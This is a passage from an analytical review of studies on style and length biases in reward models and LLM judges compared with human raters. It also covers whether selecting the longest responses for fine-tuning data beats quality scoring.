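Bharadwaj and colleagues next measured how much of each feature an answer contained, for example by counting its tokens, and correlated the difference within each pair with the choices that reward models and people made. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so neither is very strong, but they have opposite signs. The human average includes people's clear preference for structure, so their average over the other four features must be more negative than −0.12.

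The training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the dataset behind the reward models, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one of the two answers used structured formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, although people chose jargon in only about a fifth of the counterfactual pairs. A likely reason is that in ordinary data, technical terms often come with expert content. A reward model can learn that jargon goes with good answers and keep rewarding it when the content is no better. (Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data narrowed the average gap.)

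The human raters often disagreed with each other on the length pairs. Their agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing at random between the two versions would be unanimous one time in four, or somewhat less often if they could also call a tie, as these raters could. Some of the disagreement between reward models and people on length is therefore probably noise in the human votes. But noise doesn't explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time, because random votes would have pulled that share toward a half.

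The longer versions also differed in more than length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that the exercise should be aerobic and last at least 30 minutes a day, partly replaces "stress" with "cortisol levels", and is much harder to read. A person who rejects it may be objecting to the prose rather than the length. In the appendix, the prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a slip, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the structure pairs would need to be rechecked.

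Despite these problems, the result suggests another way to interpret Lukassen and colleagues' finding that the newer judges of 2026 mark down padded answers. If people also prefer the shorter of two similar answers, those judges may have moved closer to human preferences. This is only a guess, because nobody has yet tested people and these judges on the same pairs.

### Starting from the disagreements

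Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, so they could only find gaps where they looked. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft and Yonsei University, presents a method called HUB-J that finds the features from the data. It has three steps:

1. Collect cases where people and a judge disagree, and look for features that distinguish the answers the judge preferred.
2. Take cases where people and the judge agree, change one of those features in the text, and record how often the judge's verdict changes.
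3. Use a regression to estimate how far each feature shifts the judge's verdicts, and subtract that amount. The judge itself needs no retraining.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers drew 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement between people and judges from five public preference datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. (The article's subtitle gives 28.6% as the average of all five rewrites, but that average would be 16%.) GPT-4o was more sensitive than the average judge, and the list format reversed 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

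The regression corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the features had caused. That is useful for a method that takes so little compute, but about two thirds of the shifts remain.

The large effect of lists and the finding that people and reward models favor structure equally can both be true, though they seem to conflict. HUB-J looks for features in cases where people rejected the judge's choice, so it will tend to pick up lists that people didn't want. Bharadwaj and colleagues used short, single-sentence questions, where a list may nearly always help. A "comprehensive list" is probably also longer and more exhaustive than the same answer formatted with bullet points.

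A reversal in the second step is a mistake by the judge only if people would have kept their original choice after the rewrite. Some of them might have switched to the list too.

### Lawyers and longer documents

The online workers in these studies mostly read short answers to everyday questions. In professional work, a document may be longer because it covers more of the problem. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of material with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or comparing three ways of financing a deal.

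Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs. To vary quality, Yang and colleagues instructed it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The output with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and a typical excellent output was about twice as long as an intermediate one.

The lawyers preferred the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. They can't have simply been picking the longer document, or they would have matched the intended order almost every time. The size of the length gap didn't seem to matter much either. The win rate was 64.0% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% for the quarter with the largest.

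Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent output, of w_E words, and replaced its weaker rival, of w_B words, with a new one written to the same quality instructions but with a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

This reverses the length gap but keeps its size. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker output would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had already judged at the original lengths. The table shows how often they preferred the excellent output.

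| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent output longer | Excellent output shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent outputs went from winning clearly to losing slightly. To divide the original advantage into two parts, Yang and colleagues used a simple model in which L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else:

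win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about 66% of the excellent outputs' original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

Yang and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was length bias. A legal memo that considers more exceptions and competing interpretations will be longer, and the extra words are part of what makes it good. The new outputs also differed in more than length. The language model probably had to cover more points to fill three times as many words, so an output with "intermediate" instructions may no longer have been of intermediate quality. The assumption of symmetry would then fail, because Q would not stay the same.

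To separate the effects of length and analysis, the experiment would need longer versions that add no analysis, as in the padding tests of judges. Without them, it shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on something that came with length, but not whether they were wrong to choose that way.

The same lawyers also scored outputs with rubrics, which are checklists that award or subtract points for specific features of a single output. Each lawyer alternated between comparisons and rubrics from task to task. The output of higher intended quality received the higher pointwise score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Yang and colleagues see this mainly as an advantage of pairwise comparison, which also took less than half as long. But they acknowledge that comparisons may be quick partly because people use shortcuts such as length. They reversed the lengths only for comparisons,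 so it remains unclear whether the rubric scores failed to reflect real quality or were less affected by length. This gap is important for selecting training data, which mostly depends on pointwise scores.

GPT-5.4, the judge in the study, preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good outputs to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Those rates are almost the same as the lawyers' 66.9%, but we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.4 was responding to the outputs' analysis or to their length.

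### Do judges treat length as verbosity?

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), raters described answers instead of choosing between them. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 2,500 answers from 25 language models for verbosity and four other traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

Averaged by model, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras interprets the difference as an instance of the verbosity bias reported in earlier work on judges.

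That interpretation is doubtful for two reasons. First, the ratings measure verbosity, not quality, so a high rating doesn't mean the judge liked the answer. The judges may be too quick to call long answers verbose, since a complicated question can need a long answer, but that is a different error from rewarding length. Second, the human ratings were noisy. Their reliability was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 means no noise, which limits their correlation with anything else to about 0.56. Adjusting for the noise raises the human figure from 0.44 to about 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 models.

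The ratings of responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, are more relevant to quality scoring. The judges' ratings of this trait were only weakly related to length and formatting, with correlations no stronger than 0.16. But they correlated at 0.53 with how the models described themselves in a questionnaire, compared with only 0.18 for people's ratings, and adjusting for length and formatting did not remove the judges' correlation. Contreras calls this pattern suggestive, and it rests on a single test that barely reached significance. If it holds up, judges have something in common with the models they grade that people don't share, and controlling for length would not remove it.

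### A near-unanimous judge and divided readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares human and automated judgments of short stories. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before it answers, and the other came from a model without that training. The reasoning models' stories received 55.2% of the students' votes. A set of Llama and Qwen models also scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and their average score was higher for the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs.

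These two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the first is a share of individual votes and the second is a share of pairs. A majority vote of the seven readers on each pair would probably have been more lopsided than 55.2%. But in one matchup, the readers and the judge leaned in opposite directions. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, 42.9% of their votes against DeepSeek-V3, which is not clearly different from an even split, while the judge preferred R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

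The judge scored R1's stories only about a fifth of a point higher than V3's on average, but it scored them higher in nearly every pair. A filter that kept the higher-scoring story in each pair would have discarded almost all of V3's stories, which readers liked at least as much.

Length doesn't explain the readers' choices between the DeepSeek stories. R1's stories were 95 words longer on average, but readers didn't prefer longer stories. Sentence length was the feature most closely related to their overall preferences, and they tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59). The judge also scored stories with shorter sentences higher, most strongly on how engaging they were (−0.70). This looks like a human preference that the judge shares, but it can't explain the whole gap between R1 and V3, because their sentences were similar in length.

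The judge also had little human consensus to match, since any two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste, because most readers were consistent in which qualities they valued. A judge that produces one confident ranking hides those differences, whichever story it ranks higher.

The judge had passed a check against human ratings before this experiment. Its scores correlated at 0.644 with the average human rating on an older collection of stories, which varied more in quality. That agreement didn't carry over to stories from stronger models, which differed less in quality, so style could affect the outcome more.

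### Raters can be misled too

People's judgments are a better standard for what people like than for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers of varying assertiveness. Human raters underestimated the number of factual errors in the more assertive answers. A reward model trained on such ratings could reproduce them perfectly and still have a style bias, because it would have learned the raters' mistake.

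A scorer can therefore agree with raters and still be biased. The preference for structure is a simpler example because it involves no factual mistake. People and reward models both chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so both have a strong style bias by the definition used here.

Whether a developer should correct a bias that people share depends on what the scores are for. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* recommends correcting judges relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people. By that standard, a developer can keep the preference for structure but should remove the reward models' preference for longer answers. A developer who wants to select accurate responses has to test the scores for difficult questions against answers known to be right or wrong, because raters who can't check an answer can judge only its presentation.

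## Does selecting the longest responses match elaborate quality scoring?

Longest-response selection keeps the examples in a dataset whose responses contain the most tokens, so nobody has to read or grade them. In February 2024, both Zhao and colleagues at EPFL and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reported that this crude rule picked better training data than GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality grades did.

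The models in both studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use the rule of selecting the longest responses as a baseline for new selection methods, as in *T-SHIRT* (2025). The rule has a large advantage on Alpaca when a judge compares answers in pairs. The advantage is smaller on other datasets and tests, and it disappears in several of the studies' own comparisons.

### The 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca

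Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 examples, the same number as in LIMA, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on them. For comparison, they trained the same model on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest AlpaGasus grades, and on LIMA. Each model answered 1,030 instructions from five test sets, and GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders.

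The model trained on the longest responses beat LIMA, its strongest rival, in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%, with the rest tied. It also came out ahead when Google's PaLM-2 was the judge. Chen and colleagues trained the original AlpaGasus on about 9,000 examples, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison at that size, and the model trained on the 9,000 longest responses won on all five test sets.

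The comparison with the full Alpaca dataset is less controlled because the training settings differed. The model trained on the full dataset made 3 passes over its data, with examples cut off at 512 tokens. The models trained on 1,000 examples made 15 passes, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions and measures a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which is why the percentages are low. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's. In the table, "top-scored" means the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus grades, and length is the average number of characters in the AlpacaEval answers.

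| Base model | Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Full Alpaca | 2.74% | 586 | 3.74 |
| | Top-scored | 2.69% | 745 | 3.63 |
| | LIMA | 2.74% | 1,360 | 3.95 |
| | Longest | 3.16% | 1,810 | 3.96 |
| Mistral-7B | Full Alpaca | 3.42% | 450 | 5.35 |
| | Top-scored | 4.91% | 502 | 6.06 |
| | LIMA | 6.76% | 1,197 | 6.18 |
| | Longest | 7.13% | 937 | 5.80 |
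| Llama-2-13B | Full Alpaca | 3.90% | 556 | 5.40 |
| | Top-scored | 4.87% | 540 | 4.70 |
| | LIMA | 5.64% | 1,097 | 5.18 |
| | Longest | 4.80% | 1,104 | 5.32 |

On Llama-2-13B, the model trained on LIMA won both on AlpacaEval and in the head-to-head comparison. Training on the top-scored examples also did slightly better on AlpacaEval than training on the longest ones, with answers half as long. Another exception was Evol-Instruct, a dataset of 70,000 examples that ChatGPT produced by making Alpaca's instructions more complex and answering them. Training Llama-2-7B on its top-scored examples gave a win rate of 4.32%, against 4.09% for its longest ones, although the longest-response model's answers were about 60% longer.

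Most of these gaps are too small to mean much in either direction. If we treat each comparison as a win or loss, a 4% win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The longest responses' lead over LIMA on Llama-2-7B is 0.42 points, and the top-scored examples' lead on Evol-Instruct is 0.23.

The MT-Bench results are mixed as well. The longest responses beat the three alternatives in only six of nine comparisons, once by a hundredth of a point, although Zhao and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. On Mistral-7B, the longest responses did worse than both LIMA and the top-scored examples.

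The two kinds of test differ more strikingly in an appendix, where Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on the 1,000 longest responses and on 1,000 random ones from OpenHermes, a collection of about a million examples. With PaLM-2 judging pairs of answers, the longest-response model won 84.3% of comparisons and lost 5.3%. On MT-Bench, it scored 4.18 and the random one 4.06. The tests used different questions and judges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model that wins about 16 times as often as it loses might be expected to lead by more than 0.12 on a ten-point scale. As with the stories from reasoning models, a model can win most pairwise comparisons and still get only slightly higher grades.

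### The same rule on three datasets

Shen fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on subsets of Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM (also called Evol-Instruct). Shen selected the quality-scored subsets using GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy grades, as in AlpaGasus. For diverse subsets, Shen sorted the instructions into 100 clusters and drew equally from each. Unlike the EPFL study, Shen used the same training settings for each full dataset and all its subsets.

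GPT-4 compared the models on the same five test sets, and Shen reports a winning score, which Chen and colleagues had also used:

winning score = (wins − losses) / (wins + ties + losses) + 1

The score runs from 0, if a model loses every comparison, to 2, if it wins every one. A score of 1 means equal wins and losses. On one test set, the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses won 151 comparisons against the full-Alpaca model, tied 36 and lost 65, so its score was (151 − 65)/252 + 1, or 1.34. The table gives the overall scores of the longest responses against each alternative.

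| Dataset | Examples kept | Full dataset | Random | Diverse | Quality-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM | 4,200 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

Every score is above 1, a more consistent result than the EPFL benchmarks gave. The quality-scored subsets were less reliable. With 1,000 Dolly examples, the quality-scored model scored only 0.78 against the full dataset and 0.98 against a random subset, so selecting by grade did no better than selecting at random.

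The WizardLM row deserves some caution. Shen first tried the 1,000 longest responses, found that they lost to the full dataset, and raised the number to 4,200. Even then, the longest responses had only 61 more wins than losses against the quality-scored subset in 1,030 comparisons.

Both studies therefore found the smallest advantage on Evol-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its data is better than Alpaca's, so even a rough quality score finds useful examples. Another reason may be that Evol-Instruct's typical responses already teach a model to write at more length. Models trained on the full datasets wrote 850 characters on average with Evol-Instruct and 586 with Alpaca. If the average response is already fairly detailed, selecting for length changes less. Consistent with this, the longest Evol-Instruct responses beat random ones by only 39.7% to 31.2%, compared with 72.1% to 9.9%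 on Alpaca.

### Why did the long responses get low grades?

GPT-4 preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of those responses a score of only 3.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo favors long responses when it compares answers but grades training examples on other features. That explanation conflates the two judges, because GPT-4 made the comparisons.

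A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded only accuracy, while the prompt for comparing answers, which both 2024 studies took from Chen and colleagues, also mentioned level of detail.

Accuracy is also an odd standard for many long responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 5.0 both to a response that corrected a false statement about the capital of France and to one that finished the proverb beginning "An apple a day". Short, checkable answers like these can be perfectly accurate, but it is hard to say what would make a story perfectly accurate, and a long factual answer makes more claims that could be wrong.

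Chen and colleagues also tried grading for helpfulness. A model trained on about 2,000 examples selected this way beat one trained on the full Alpaca dataset on three of four test sets. None of the three studies reports whether the helpfulness grades ranked the longest responses any higher.

A mediocre response can still be good training data, because the grade applies to the response in the dataset, while GPT-4 judges what the trained model writes later. An essay with a factual error can teach a model how to organize an essay, and the model will take most of its facts from its earlier training.

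The quality scores were also a weak baseline, because they were given in half-point steps and thousands of examples tied. To fill the quality-scored WizardLM subset, Shen took all 172 examples with a grade of 5 and drew the remaining 4,028 at random from those with 4.5. About 96% of that subset was therefore a random sample of tied examples, whereas the length ranking could pick out the very longest responses. DEITA's finer scores would have been a harder test, but neither study included them. These studies show only that length can beat one cheap judge's accuracy grades, not that it can beat elaborate scoring.

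### Did the judges just like long answers?

Training on long responses may produce a model that writes long answers, and GPT-4 may give those answers higher scores because of their length. Zhao and colleagues ran several controls and call the results conclusive evidence against this. The controls do rule out the simplest version of this problem, but they may not rule out that GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that look detailed.

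LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca responses, yet the Llama-2-7B models trained on the two sets gave answers of similar length on the five test sets. Length alone therefore can't explain the win over LIMA. The printed examples suggest part of the reason. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the LIMA model repeatedly named the same restaurant and ran out of space before the fifth day. The longest-response model covered all five days, although it described a famous cheese that doesn't exist. A judge would be right to prefer the complete itinerary. But in the AlpacaEval results, the two Llama-2-13B models were the closest match in length, and the LIMA model scored higher.

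A model ends an answer by producing an end-of-text token. Zhao and colleagues blocked this token for the first 150 tokens in the models trained on full Alpaca and on the top-scored examples, which made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest responses. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred the longest-response model, so length alone doesn't explain their preference. However, a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will often write repetitive or irrelevant text, which even a judge that strongly favors fluent elaboration could reject.

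Zhao and colleagues also raised the maximum answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Its average answer grew by more than a third, and its win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. This control is weaker than it looks, because only answers that had reached the old limit could change. It shows only that the judge doesn't reward text past 2,048 tokens.

Asking for longer or shorter answers in the prompt is a more natural way to change their length. This had no effect on Llama-2-7B, but on Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues could lengthen the rival models' answers by asking for a certain number of paragraphs. The full-Alpaca model then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-response model. In the other comparison, they also asked the longest-response model to use as few words as possible, and it averaged 158 tokens, against 143 for the top-scored model. The longest-response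 model won both comparisons.

I find this the most persuasive of the length controls, particularly the comparison in which the winner's answers were shorter.

Equal averages still allow large differences within individual pairs, and responses of equal length can differ in style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) would have helped a little, but it appeared in April, after both studies.

Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human choices between the longest-response model and the full-Alpaca model on 100 instructions, and the longest-response model won 71.0% of them. They told the raters to consider only relevance and helpfulness, and to ignore length and an engaging tone. This is good evidence that the gain over full Alpaca wasn't limited to language-model judges. But the raters never saw answers from the LIMA or top-scored models, so the study can't show that people prefer length-selected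 data to quality-scored data. AlpaGasus had also beaten full Alpaca in its own human study.

Shen removed "level of details" from GPT-4's judging instructions and told it not to let length influence its evaluation. On the comparison between Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses and the full dataset, 94.17% of the verdicts matched the original ones. Shen reasonably concludes that the evaluation doesn't depend on the choice of prompt. But this doesn't show that the verdicts were free of length bias, because a judge that ignored the new instruction would also give the same verdicts. The judges that Hou and colleagues tested, most of which favored length, also barely changed their verdicts after a similar instruction.

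Shen also read GPT-4's explanations for 50 of the longest-response model's wins over full Alpaca. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, which Shen agreed was more helpful. GPT-4 chose a worse answer because of its detail in only 4. Shen calls this an 8% false positive rate, but the count depends on one reader's standard, which seems lenient.

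One of the 33 cases shows why. The instruction is to put the magazine *Inc.* into one of several listed categories. The full-Alpaca model answers "Business News", which is correct and complete. The longest-response model describes the magazine's topics, publishing schedule and circulation but never gives a category. GPT-4 gave the short answer 7 and the long one 9. In another case, the question is which topics are most common in computer science interviews. A sentence naming five topics got 7, and a bulleted list of 29, including blockchain and virtual reality, got 10, though a list that long hardly identifies the most common topics.

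The same experiments could give different results with current judges. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges prefer expanded answers, Claude prefers shorter ones, and GPT-4o is close to neutral.

### Tests without a judge

Benchmarks with known answers don't require a judge. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-2-7B scored 53.1% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the longest responses raised the average by about one point, as did fine-tuning on the top-scored examples, while the curated LIMA dataset raised it to 55.9%.

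Results were similar on three summarization tests, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The model trained on the longest responses scored slightly higher than the model trained on the top-scored responses on two tests and slightly lower on the third, with no gap larger than half a point.

Shen's benchmark results are more favorable to length. The table shows average scores on seven tests that don't require long answers.

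| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Full dataset | 46.2 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Random | 47.9 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Diverse | 47.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Quality-scored | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| Longest | 49.9 | 50.5 | 49.2 |

The longest responses ranked first on the benchmarks when selected from Alpaca and Dolly. When selected from WizardLM, they ranked below the quality-scored, diverse and even random subsets, although GPT-4 had preferred them to all three.

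In two of the tests, BIG-Bench Hard and the school math test GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These two tests account for more than half of the longest responses' lead over the quality-scored subset on Alpaca and nearly nine tenths on Dolly. On BIG-Bench Hard, the original model scored 39.6. Training on the quality-scored Alpaca subset lowered this to 35.7 and training on the diverse subset lowered it to 31.9, while training on the longest responses raised it to 41.3. One possible reason is that short training responses discourage a model from writing out its steps. If so, long responses partly protect an ability the model already had. No judge's preferences could produce this effect, so it is some of the best evidence that selecting for length has a real benefit.

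### Rewriting the responses

Zhao and colleagues got the largest gains in the EPFL study by also having GPT-3.5-Turbo criticize each of the 1,000 longest responses and then write a better version with the same content. The prompt suggested adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words". Later studies of style bias tested similar features.

| Base model and source of responses | Win rate before rewriting | Win rate after | Length before | Length after |
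|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16% | 6.00% | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13% | 11.74% | 937 | 1,170 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80% | 8.44% | 1,104 | 1,646 |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09% | 5.12% | 1,866 | 1,289 |

On Llama-2-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate almost doubled while answers became slightly shorter. With Evol-Instruct, answers were about 31% shorter and the win rate still rose. Zhao and colleagues cite results like these as evidence that length doesn't drive the scores, and they are right about length. But the rewriting also deliberately changed style. A judge that favors bullet points and thorough-sounding prose would produce the same pattern, and controlling for length could not detect that bias.

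Some of the improvement may be real. The rewritten Alpaca data raised Llama-2-7B's average on the four multiple-choice tests to 56.4%, above LIMA. About four fifths of the gain over the original model came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. So the rewritten responses may have made the model more careful, but they didn't noticeably increase its knowledge.

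Selecting by length may also have contributed little to the rewritten model's success. An earlier project, Reflection-Tuning, had used ChatGPT to improve all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The resulting Llama-2-7B model had a win rate of 5.93%, almost the same as the 6.00% from 1,000 rewritten long responses. Selection did make the training set 52 times smaller, but the higher win rate seems to have come mostly from the rewriting.

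### What do long responses teach?

Zhao and colleagues propose that long responses contain more information to learn from. A later study, *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), offers some support. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of Alpaca texts and the number of features they activated. But almost any longer text, even a rambling one, will activate more features, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra features are useful.

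The amount of text can't fully explain why training on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses works well. The full Alpaca dataset contains those responses and 51,000 others, yet models trained on it did worse. On Llama-2-7B, training on LIMA also did worse, even though its responses are twice as long. Leaving out short responses may matter as much as including long ones. In Shen's experiments, models trained on only the shortest responses had winning scores between 0.15 and 0.21 against models trained on the full datasets, so they lost at least 79% of comparisons.

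Another proposal is that long responses are harder to overfit, meaning that the model can't simply memorize them. Zhao and colleagues found that the training loss fell more slowly on the longest responses than on random or short ones, which supports the claim that long responses are harder to fit. This result doesn't show whether the model learns anything more general from them, and the evidence for that is again mostly the judges' verdicts. Memorization is a reasonable concern with 15 passes over 1,000 examples, but Shen found the same advantage on Alpaca with only 3 passes.

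Shen, by contrast, thinks fine-tuning mainly teaches style. A model has already learned that Paris is the capital of France, so an example stating this fact teaches it little, but a detailed response teaches it how to talk to people helpfully. On this view, length selection works because of style, and a judge can fairly reward style. But helpful detail and mere wordiness would both raise the win rate, as the magazine example shows.

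Task type may explain much of the result. Shen found that 70% of the instructions for Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses had "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" as their main verb. Selecting for length therefore favors writing tasks, and the test sets contain many similar open-ended requests. The longest-response model could do well because it was trained on such tasks, regardless of how long the responses were.

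Quality scores can change the mix of tasks too. The AlpaGasus filter removed 88% of Alpaca's coding examples but 82% of the dataset overall, and Chen and colleagues blame this for their model's weaker results on coding. With OpenHermes, Zhao and colleagues tried choosing the longest responses from each source separately, so that no source dropped out. The MT-Bench score rose from 4.18 to 4.31 on Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 on Mistral-7B. These are small gains, but they suggest that a pure length ranking narrows the data too much. (Training Mistral-7B on all million examples gave 7.22.)

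Necula and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving each group of examples the same total number of tokens, counting instructions and responses together. The model still predicted unseen responses best when trained on examples whose responses were long relative to their prompts. Necula and colleagues argue that this strengthens Zhao and colleagues' case.

It does so only in part, because an equal total doesn't mean an equal amount of training on responses. In the FLAN data, high-ratio examples had a median of 44 prompt tokens and about 25 response tokens, while the other examples had medians of about 114 and 3. Since the model learns mainly from response tokens, the high-ratio group gave it far more to learn from. The tasks also differed. In one high-ratio example, the model has to write a positive restaurant review, while in a low-ratio one it has to decide whether a given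 review is positive. Even the high-ratio responses, with a median of about 25 tokens, were far shorter than the answers Zhao and colleagues selected from Alpaca.

Separating the effect of length from the effect of task requires comparing long and short responses to the same instructions. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) includes a small test of this kind, using the same 50 problems with correct solutions of about 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens. Longer solutions helped only slightly.

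## Does the length result hold for larger datasets, reasoning traces and scores without a judge?

Most of the evidence for longest-response selection comes from Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM, which have between 15,000 and 70,000 examples. Developers often choose from millions of examples. Grading that many with a strong judge is expensive, so some score each example with the model they plan to train, but length affects those scores too.

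Selecting by length in larger datasets has helped one model and made little difference to another. It has also worked for reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, though probably in large part because long traces tend to come from hard problems.

### Selecting from millions of examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods that need no outside judge. They selected 10,000 of the roughly one million examples in OpenHermes 2.5 and 10,000 of the roughly 440,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection and on five random samples. The table gives the average of six scores for reasoning, math, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. None of these tests uses a judge.

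| Selection | Llama3, OpenHermes | Llama3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Random, average of five | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, best of five | 54.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD (how little the instruction helps to predict the response) | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
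| SelectIT (the model's own ratings) | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy (total surprise) | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol (unlike earlier choices) | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP (text that compresses poorly) | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Token length | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |

Apart from token length, no method beat the best random run by more than a point, and on OpenHermes three did worse than the worst random run with both models. Xia and colleagues found no statistically significant gain over random selection for any of the six. But their test pooled benchmarks with typical scores from about 35 to over 80, so it could easily have missed a small gain.

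Selecting by token length beat the random average by 3.2 points with Llama3 on OpenHermes and by 2.2 on WildChat. Nearly two thirds of the OpenHermes gain came from IFEval, which counts twice in the average. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. With Qwen2, length selection gained 0.1 points on OpenHermes and lost 0.6 on WildChat. Xia and colleagues call the method stable and suggest that it helps weaker base models most. The results fit the claim about weaker models better than the claim of stability, but two models aren't enough to establish it.

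Xia and colleagues also sorted the examples into clusters first, then selected the longest within each cluster, taking a number proportional to the cluster's size. The clusters may explain part of the gain. Cross-entropy also favors long responses, because it adds up how surprising each token is without dividing by the number of tokens, yet it gave the worst results on OpenHermes. When they applied it within clusters, its average score rose by 4.9 points with Llama3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. They report no results for length selection without clusters, so we don't know whether it would have done as badly as cross-entropy did.

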